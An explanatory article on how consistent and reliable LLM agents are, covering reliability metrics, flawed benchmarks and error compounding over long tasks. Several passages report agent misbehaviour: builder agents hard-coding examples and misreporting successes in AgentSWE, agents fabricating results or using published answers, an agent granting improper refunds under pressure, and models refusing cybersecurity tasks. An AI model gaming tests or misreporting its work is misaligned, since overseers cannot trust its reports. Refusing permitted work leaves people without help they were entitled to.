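Two runs of the same task can both succeed but take different steps. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any differences between runs came from the models. The models were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and ran at temperature 1.

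The choice and order of tools were fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments, meaning the details the agent filled in for each call, were less stable, at 0.69. Part of this gap comes from Yagubyan's method, which compares arguments step by step and scores zero wherever two runs call different tools, so a change of tool lowers both numbers. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

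Vague requests made the arguments less consistent. Their similarity was 0.52 for requests like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 for clearer tasks. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps. Even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, which makes this finding less striking.

Runs with unstable tool choices tended to fail more often, but differences in the arguments passed to tools had no clear link to failure. Yagubyan concludes that these differences are mostly harmless, as when one run searches for "Alice" and another for "alice". That may be true of office tasks with tools that tolerate small differences, but the same kind of variation is more worrying in a hospital.

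Bellibatlu's team ran the two small models on 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents read patient records, order tests and request medication. Each model attempted each task five times at a temperature of 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for 1,000 runs in all. At 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order or recorded a result in at least one run on 43 of the tasks, and its actions differed between runs on all 43. In 28 of these tasks, it entered different clinical content, such as another dose or test code. In 26, it acted in some runs but not in others, although doing nothing was the right choice in some tasks.

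In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered the whole reading under the code for the upper number. Another entered 118 under the code for the lower number, and a third entered 77 under that code.

A pass-or-fail score can hide differences in what an agent does from run to run. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs received the same verdict, which was always failure. Across both models and both temperatures, the actions changed but the verdict did not in 38 cases, and all five runs failed in 36 of them. In the other two, every run passed, and the runs differed only in how the agent labelled the same procedure. The results therefore show variation in how small models fail, not in how capable agents succeed. This variation could still matter to a patient, since a missing order and a wrong dose carry different dangers.

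A study that reruns each task more times will find more unstable tasks, because a task that looks stable over five runs may show a difference on the sixth. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report how often two runs of the same task disagree, a rate that doesn't grow with the number of runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 33% of pairs disagreed at the lower temperature and 78% at the higher one.

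### Twelve measures of reliability

pass^k combines two things, because it is high only if an agent is both capable and consistent. Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure reliability separately from capability. They defined 12 measures in the four groups that they took from safety-critical engineering. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
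| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across repeated runs |
| Consistency | Action mix | How often each type of action appears in each run |
| Consistency | Action order | The sequence of actions in each run |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls across runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with and without failing tools |
| Robustness | Environment | Success before and after changes to data formats and tool names |
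| Robustness | Prompt | Success on original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successful runs and on failed runs |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence and outcome, run by run |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

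Outcome consistency depends on p̂ₜ, the share of runs that succeed on task t, and averages over all T tasks:

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. With enough runs, Agent A would score 1 and Agent B would score 0.16, although both succeed 70% of the time. An agent that failed every task would also score 1. With only five runs per task, scores are higher on average, because a few random results are often split unevenly between success and failure. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.20 instead of 0.

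Prompt robustness divides the success rate on reworded instructions by the rate on the originals, and caps the result at 1:

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1)

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when people reword their requests would score 0.75. The measures for faults and changed environments work the same way.

For calibration, the researchers sort runs into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. In each bin b, they compare the average confidence c̄_b with the share of runs that succeeded, ȳ_b. They then weight each gap by the number of runs in the bin, n_b, out of N in total:

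P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Discrimination looks at every possible pair of one successful and one failed run, and asks how often the agent was more confident in the successful one:

P_AUROC = (pairs in which the success had higher confidence) / (n_succ × n_fail)

An agent that guessed its confidence at random would score about 0.5. An agent can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. If it reports 70% confidence in every cancellation and gets 70% of them right, its calibration is perfect, but the airline can't tell which ones to check. The Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, covers both.

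The safety score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much it matters:

R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

S_comp is the share of tasks without a violation. Each task with a violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its worst violation, and S_harm is 1 minus the average weight. An agent that broke rules in 10% of tasks, with an average weight of 0.5, would score 0.95.

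The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

### What the tests found

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They attempted 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had checked for errors. Each task ran five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of someone typing in a hurry, injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of calls, and changed the names and formats of data. After each run, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o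 judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Success rates climbed steadily on both benchmarks. The small gains in overall reliability were uneven, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Outcome consistency remained low even among the newest models. In *New Paper*, an article about an earlier version with 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put it between 30% and 75%. They later corrected an error in their description of the calculation, so the range may have changed. Agents also tended to use a similar mix of actions each time but in a different order. Yagubyan's agents varied the order less, perhaps because their tasks were so short.

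Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence predicted which runs would succeed no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline could not have used most of these agents' confidence to decide which cases needed checking. With only 26 tasks, a few hard ones can dominate the discrimination score.

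Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare.

In the robustness tests, most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but rewording the instructions lowered some models' success considerably, particularly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters. A τ-bench agent has only a few tools to choose from, which limits how much a slight misreading can change what it does. On GAIA, a slight misreading may lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

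The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because the fault test seems to have been mild. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiments worked this way, only about one in ten injected faults reached the agent, or roughly 2% of all calls. An agent making ten calls would have encountered no faults in about four out of five runs.

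The reworded instructions were imperfect too. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. A reworded version names both France and Paris, leaving the agent only the population to find. Rewordings that add information like this would make agents look less sensitive to wording than they are, and any that lost information would make them look more sensitive.

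### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main claim is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their evidence covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a page by the same team, reports that an agent's scores can differ substantially between the two benchmarks, so a third might show another trend. Other scaffolds could also change the results, as they did for individual models on ShellBench. Rabanser and colleagues ran the agents at temperature zero, which removes a major source of variation, so agents at ordinary temperatures may be less consistent than those tested.

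The overall score also depends on how the researchers weighted its parts. Two-ninths of it comes from the measures for faults and changed environments, on which most models already scored close to the maximum and had little room to improve. Including these two measures partly explains the slow trend. The individual measures are more informative, and they support the claim best for outcome consistency and for discrimination on GAIA.

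Reliability may be improving quickly even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if the trend continued linearly, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, but this is their judgement and not a result of the study.

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in whether their failures are predictable. A more basic objection to measuring this separately is that agents will become reliable anyway once they are capable enough. Rabanser's team accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that developers keep moving on to harder tasks. They argue that in high-stakes work without human supervision, unpredictable failures stop mattering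 only at a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to get there.

The objection applies to outcome consistency to some extent well before an agent is perfect. An agent with an average success rate of a must score at least (2a − 1)², however its failures are spread across tasks. That minimum is only 0.16 at a 70% success rate, but 0.81 at 95%. The formula also lowers the score of a model that is starting to improve, because an agent that always fails scores 1 and becomes less consistent as it begins to succeed some of the time. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, although Rabanser and colleagues attribute it to the larger models having more ways to solve a task.

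Capability doesn't guarantee the other qualities in the same way. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time may still be unable to identify which 1% it got wrong, and those failures may have serious consequences.

The Thinkingbox results support this reply at today's success rates. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same success rate, but Opus 5 passed nearly twice as many tasks in all 20 runs (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by success rate but second by pass^20.

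The same results suggest that the finding of slow progress may already be out of date for consistency. Neither Opus 5 nor GPT-6 Astra was among the 15 models in the earlier study. GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results on 71% of the Thinkingbox tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on only 25%. There were more tasks that GPT-6 Astra always passed and more that it never passed, and its success rate was slightly lower. Opus 5 had mixed results on 32% of the tasks, compared with 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra still could not be relied on to repeat a success on between a quarter and a third of the tasks. This is also only one benchmark, and a model that repeatedly fails because of the same feature of a test will look consistent on it.

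## How far can the benchmark scores themselves be trusted?

An agent may fail the same task every time because the grader has the wrong answer. Other flaws raise scores, as when a grader passes an agent that did no work. Researchers have documented both problems in some of the most widely used benchmarks.

### Wrong answers in the airline tasks

In one τ-bench airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation for a delay only with a change or cancellation, so the agent should offer nothing. The answer key included a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

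In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the benchmark's own answers to 24 of the 50 airline tasks were faulty. Some put the wrong passengers on a booking or charged for bags that should have been free. Others accepted only one of several correct results, such as a booking with no bags but not the same booking with three free bags. An agent could still pass such a task by luck, which may be why the paper puts the highest achievable score at roughly 70% rather than 52%, the share of tasks without faulty answers. The customer briefs for 31 of the 50 tasks also left out details that mattered for grading, even though Yao and colleagues had rewritten the briefs to remove ambiguity.

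Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited the same tasks before learning of this work and found 25 faulty ones. The two audits agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, 20 of which both list as faulty. The nine disagreements suggest that it isn't always obvious whether a task is faulty. One correction by Cuadron and colleagues looks doubtful. It has the agent cancel a booking because the customer says someone approved it by phone, but the policy doesn't allow cancellation on that ground.

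Rabanser and colleagues calculated their twelve reliability measures on 26 tasks without known errors and compared the results with those on all 50 tasks. Accuracy was significantly higher on the 26. Calibration also improved for almost every agent, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the grader wrongly fails it. Consistency did not reliably rise, probably because an agent that fails an impossible task in all five runs gets a perfect consistency score, which is lost when the task is left out.

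Kirgis and colleagues report that average pass^5 across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they excluded the 25 tasks they had identified as faulty. Both figures correspond to about ten tasks per agent (20.8% of 50 and 40.0% of 25). Agents almost never passed the excluded tasks reliably, so removing them halved the number of tasks but hardly changed the number of successes.

### Credit for doing nothing

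Kirgis and colleagues used models to screen for faults, but their instructions to those models covered only failed runs. A search of failed runs can find errors that lower scores, but not tasks that are too easy to pass.

In 38% of the original airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the correct response leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that a program returning only empty replies passes all of these tasks. It therefore scores 38%, higher than the 35% GPT-4o achieved in the original study.

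This does not make every agent's score 38 points too high, because an agent that reads the policy and correctly refuses the request deserves its pass. But an agent that crashes at the start gets the same mark. Correcting an answer key can add to the problem. In the delayed-flight task, the corrected answer leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing now passes. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-Bench on which the grader cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing.

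Zhu and colleagues drew on such problems to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is built around two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Under a third part, which covers reporting, designers should state known flaws, give the statistical uncertainty and include suitable baselines. The score of a do-nothing agent would be a useful baseline for τ-bench.

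The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table gives some of the errors the researchers measured.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Reported effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents had access to the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
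| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the input values but not their shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | The grader ignored irrelevant extra text and accepted some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks only) | Live websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

The estimate that the agent's score on OSWorld's Chrome tasks was 28 points too low is probably an upper limit. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks (28%), and the agent would have had to pass all 13 to score 28 points higher.

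The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. Its grader had counted one kind of attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command never ran. This error inflated scores by 32.5 points.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Software engineers had already checked SWE-bench Verified for these problems. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500. It then became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many tests reject correct work, and some of the answers appeared in models' training data.

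OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found that 59.4% had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, as in one task whose tests covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

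The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is well above an earlier estimate of 5–10% on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that had no inside knowledge and failed all 82 tasks could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure further progress.

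OpenAI's second reason was *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code that developers often use to train models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't call for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software.

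OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed some of them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

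These results show that the models had memorized some tasks, but they don't show how many points this added to their scores. A model that has memorized the original fix can also pass a faulty test that rejects every other correct solution. A rise of a few points could therefore come from better programming or from more memorization. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark could no longer distinguish the two, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

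Scores can also change without any change in the model. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and performance improved significantly. Comparing scores from before and after the upgrade would therefore overstate the models' progress.

### Fitting to the visible examples

A developer who can see a benchmark's tasks can tune an agent to them without making it better at anything else. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap, between performance on seen and unseen cases, when the developer is itself an AI agent. In ten of the tasks, a coding agent receives two example cases and a written requirement for a new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. It builds the new agent and gets scores on the examples as it works. The researchers then run the finished agent on six cases the builder never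 saw, and a language model grades the results against the requirement.

Five models each attempted the ten tasks, for 50 runs in all. In 11 runs, the new agent finished at 90 or above out of 100 on the examples, but those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. In one run, the builder had written the two examples directly into its agent's code.

Fitting to the examples doesn't account for the whole drop. The unseen cases deliberately cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so an incomplete agent would do badly on them even if nobody had tuned it to the examples. Also, across the 50 builds, 58% of the recorded runs on unseen cases failed basic validity checks, nearly all because of an error or a timeout. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ten tasks with more time per case and an extra requirement on how the agent should run, the average on unseen cases rose from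 9.9 to 31.5, still far below the 70.3 on the examples.

In another five tasks, the builder has to improve an existing agent. These tasks give a cleaner comparison because the examples and the unseen cases come from the same pool. The average improvement was 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 points on the unseen cases. Chance would produce some of this difference, since the researchers kept whichever version scored highest on the examples, and the highest of several scores is usually partly luck. But in 14 of the 25 runs, the builder's code was also fitted to the examples. In one of these runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and gave its agent instructions written for the types of task in the examples. The agent gained 59.4 points on the examples and lost 15.1 on the unseen cases.

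The builders' own accounts were also unreliable as a check, since nine of 61 final reports claimed successes that the records contradicted. None of the five models was a Claude or GPT-6 model, so the results may not hold for those. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the builders, but it also helped draft the task materials and graded the ten tasks that started from nothing. Any preference for its own work did not put it first on those ten tasks, where it averaged 13.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 19.1.

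### What full trajectories show

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public project from a group at Princeton University, runs many agents on a common system, reports their costs alongside their success rates and keeps their full trajectories. Automated reading of its τ-bench airline runs found very different mistakes. In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. In another, an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay instead of $100. An ordinary pass-or-fail score would count both as equal failures, along with any run in which the agent gave up.

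Some agents took shortcuts, such as finding published answers or making up results they were supposed to compute. A shortcut may show some skill, but not the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, and it may not work on a customer's task.

Trajectories can also show that a low score understates an agent's ability. Kirgis and colleagues collected such cases from several research groups. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. In one cybersecurity test, installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, overly strict limits on numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's performance. Some models also refused cybersecurity tasks they may have been able to do, and the graders counted these refusals as failures.

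The same researchers looked at 13 sound airline tasks in which the customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline choosing between these older models by pass^5 alone would have missed this difference. With so few tasks, the exact ratio is uncertain.

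Reading trajectories is slow, so researchers use language models for much of it. In the airline audit, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, while the human reviewers judged 25 to be faulty. The models missed very few of those 25, which makes them useful for narrowing a search, but each also flagged about ten tasks that the reviewers considered sound.

### How much of a score is chance?

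A benchmark with perfect tasks and a perfect grader would still give only an estimate, because its tasks are a small sample of the work an agent could face. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and passes 60. If the tasks are a random sample from some larger body of work, the score's *standard error*, the typical size of the gap between it and the agent's success rate on the whole body, is

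SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either side, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. To halve the error, the researchers would need 400 tasks.

Running the same 100 tasks again is cheaper than writing 300 new ones, but it removes only part of the error. With T tasks and K runs of each,

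SE² = V_tasks / T + V_runs / (T × K)

V_tasks measures how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and V_runs measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the V_runs term in the standard error. For an agent with a 60% success rate, V_tasks and V_runs add up to 0.24. If each is 0.12, the standard error falls from 4.9 points with one run per task to 3.8 with five, and more runs can't bring it below 3.5.

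If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others, V_runs is zero, and repeating the tasks adds no information. Its score could still change on a different set of 100 tasks, which might include more of the ones it can do. Repeated runs are enough to measure how the agent does on those exact tasks, but not to estimate how it will do with an airline's customers next month.

Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks. The Princeton group's page for *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which has 26 tasks, lists the two most accurate agents at 83.1% and 80.8%. Each agent ran every task five times, so the gap is three successes out of 130 runs. The first agent's published consistency score implies that the choice of tasks alone gives its accuracy a standard error of about six points, more than twice the gap. Comparing agents on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, because a hard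 task tends to lower both scores, but a 2.3-point gap is still too small to show which agent is more accurate.

The standard error formulas also assume that the tasks are a random sample, but designers choose tasks for many reasons, including how easy they are to grade. The uncertainty about an agent's performance at work is therefore larger than the standard error, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't reduce the extra uncertainty.

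### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models?

A developer choosing between two models may only need a benchmark to rank them correctly, which even a flawed benchmark can often do. Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible, and that two models would pass 90% and 70% of the rest. They will score 72% and 56%. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 16, so chance could more easily reverse the order.

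The argument holds when a flaw affects all the models about equally and the real differences between them are large. It fails when a flaw hurts some models more than others. Cuadron and colleagues tested three models on the original airline tasks and on a corrected version, with three runs of each:

| Model | Original tasks (%) | Corrected tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 |
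| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first in the corrected benchmark. The original scores were only six points apart, which could be chance on 50 tasks, so the original benchmark mostly hid a large difference rather than clearly reversing it. But if the faulty tasks had been impossible for every agent, GPT-5 should still have led the original ranking. A wrong answer key may reward agents for breaking the rules, for example when the key includes a forbidden certificate, and so penalize the agents that follow the rules best. Kirgis and colleagues therefore treated it as a warning sign when stronger agents failed a task more often than weaker ones. The corrected version also has clearer customer briefs, which may have helped GPT-5 more than the others.

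Contamination can also affect models unequally, since developers train on different data. According to Zhu and colleagues, incomplete tests made 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect. Most positions were right, so the leaderboard was still a fair guide to which agents were strong or weak, but it was a poor guide to which of two agents ranked next to each other was better.

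An airline also needs to know whether the best agent mishandles one customer in five or one in fifty. It can't learn this from a benchmark with a large share of faulty tasks, even if the benchmark ranks every model correctly.

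## Do small errors add up over many steps?

An agent has more chances to make a mistake in a long task than in a short one. If one mistake ruins the result, an agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks. How quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer depends on whether it repairs its mistakes and whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

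Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps right with probability

P(n) = pⁿ

At p = 0.99, it completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. To find the length at which it succeeds with some chosen probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

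n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this gives 69 steps. The table shows the lengths for other values.

| Success rate per step | Length completed 50% of the time | Length completed 80% of the time | Length completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

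Pessimists about long tasks point out that, for any fixed per-step success rate p below 1, the chance of completing the task falls towards zero as the number of steps n grows. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this kind of argument in 2023 in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score but makes the 50% length ten times as long. When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Scores on short tests could therefore seem to level off while the length of the tasks agents can complete keeps doubling.

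The two conclusions are compatible because the pessimists hold p fixed as the task gets longer, while the optimists let p improve. Both assume that errors are independent and that agents never repair them.

### How often agents repair their mistakes

If an agent catches and fully repairs a share c of its errors, the error rate that matters falls from 1 − p to

(1 − p)(1 − c)

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and repairs a fraction c = 0.9 of its errors, its rate of unrepaired errors is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per step, the same as for an agent with p = 0.999 that repairs nothing. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps without repairs to 693. Repairing half of the errors only doubles that length, to 138 steps. The calculation ignores the steps that repairs take and assumes that no damage remains after a repair.

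In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recover from their errors without help. They labelled the errors in 1,259 trajectories from agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models proposed the labels, and researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks from OSWorld and 32.8% on web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, though one took 78. In one web task, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognized the problem one step later and went back to the airline's site.

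Newer models may be better at recovering from errors. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. By the formula above, the first rate would let an agent complete tasks almost three times as long as it could without recovery, and the second almost twice as long.

The simple model also treats every unrepaired error as fatal, which is too strict. When the agent made errors and recovered from none of them, it still succeeded in 20.6% of trajectories. It succeeded in 18.0% when it recovered from only some of its errors, and in 60.0% when it recovered from all of them. Full recovery probably has a higher success rate partly because it is more common on easier tasks, which are also easier to finish.

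Many errors do little harm. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found 381 errors in 50 failed trajectories, but counted only one in each trajectory as the critical error. For predicting success, p should therefore be the chance of avoiding a critical error, which is higher than the chance of avoiding every error.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, made an explicit error in 96% of its trajectories on τ²-Bench, according to a language-model judge in *ReflectPO* (2026), and the model's recovery from these errors was limited. An agent can't repair an error it has no sign of. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an annotation of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. By then, the agent may have built a lot of other work on the mistake.

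### A constant rate of failure

Steps are an awkward unit for real work, since one agent may edit a file in a single step and another in five. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) instead measures a task by the time a person would need for it. His model assumes that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute of that human time stays the same throughout the task. This is called a *constant hazard rate* in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last.

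Let λ be the failure rate per minute, and divide a task of t minutes into m short slices. The agent fails in each slice with probability λt/m, so it gets through all of them with probability (1 − λt/m)ᵐ. As the slices become shorter, this approaches

S(t) = e^(−λt)

To find the length T_q at which the agent succeeds with probability q, set S(T_q) = q, which gives T_q = −ln(q)/λ. The ratio of the 80% time horizon to the 50% time horizon doesn't depend on λ:

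T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, because three tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, have about a 50% chance of all succeeding (0.8³ = 0.512). The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

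Ord compares the 50% horizon to the half-life of a radioactive substance. The agent's chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on its progress so far, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. New fits to data from METR, a research organization that estimates time horizons, had suggested that the rate falls. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the fitted curves can't establish this. If some tasks are harder than others, the average curve can look as if the failure rate falls even when it is constant within every task. Researchers can learn more from experiments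 that control the task and check every step.

### Carrying out a plan without mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only execution, since it gives the model the plan and all the facts it needs. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "chair" (14) and "river" (−30), the correct totals are 14 and then −16.

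The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the chance that the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant success rate of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, but success rates on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, rather than staying constant.

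Models could do much more in one reply when they reasoned first. A second test measured the largest number of words that a model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If each addition were an independent step, GPT-5 would be making about one error in 10,000 steps. But a model can add numbers in any order and combine the subtotals, so this task is easier than a chain in which every step depends on the last. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

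### Errors that lead to more errors

The decline over many turns could happen because the conversation gets longer, because it fills up with the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct history, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors rose. One plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely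 way, and a list full of wrong totals is most likely to continue with another wrong one.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier mistakes no longer made them less accurate. At turn 100, they were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Ignoring those answers works for a running sum because the conversation contains everything needed to recalculate the total, but an agent that has cancelled the wrong booking has to take that mistake into account in its later steps.

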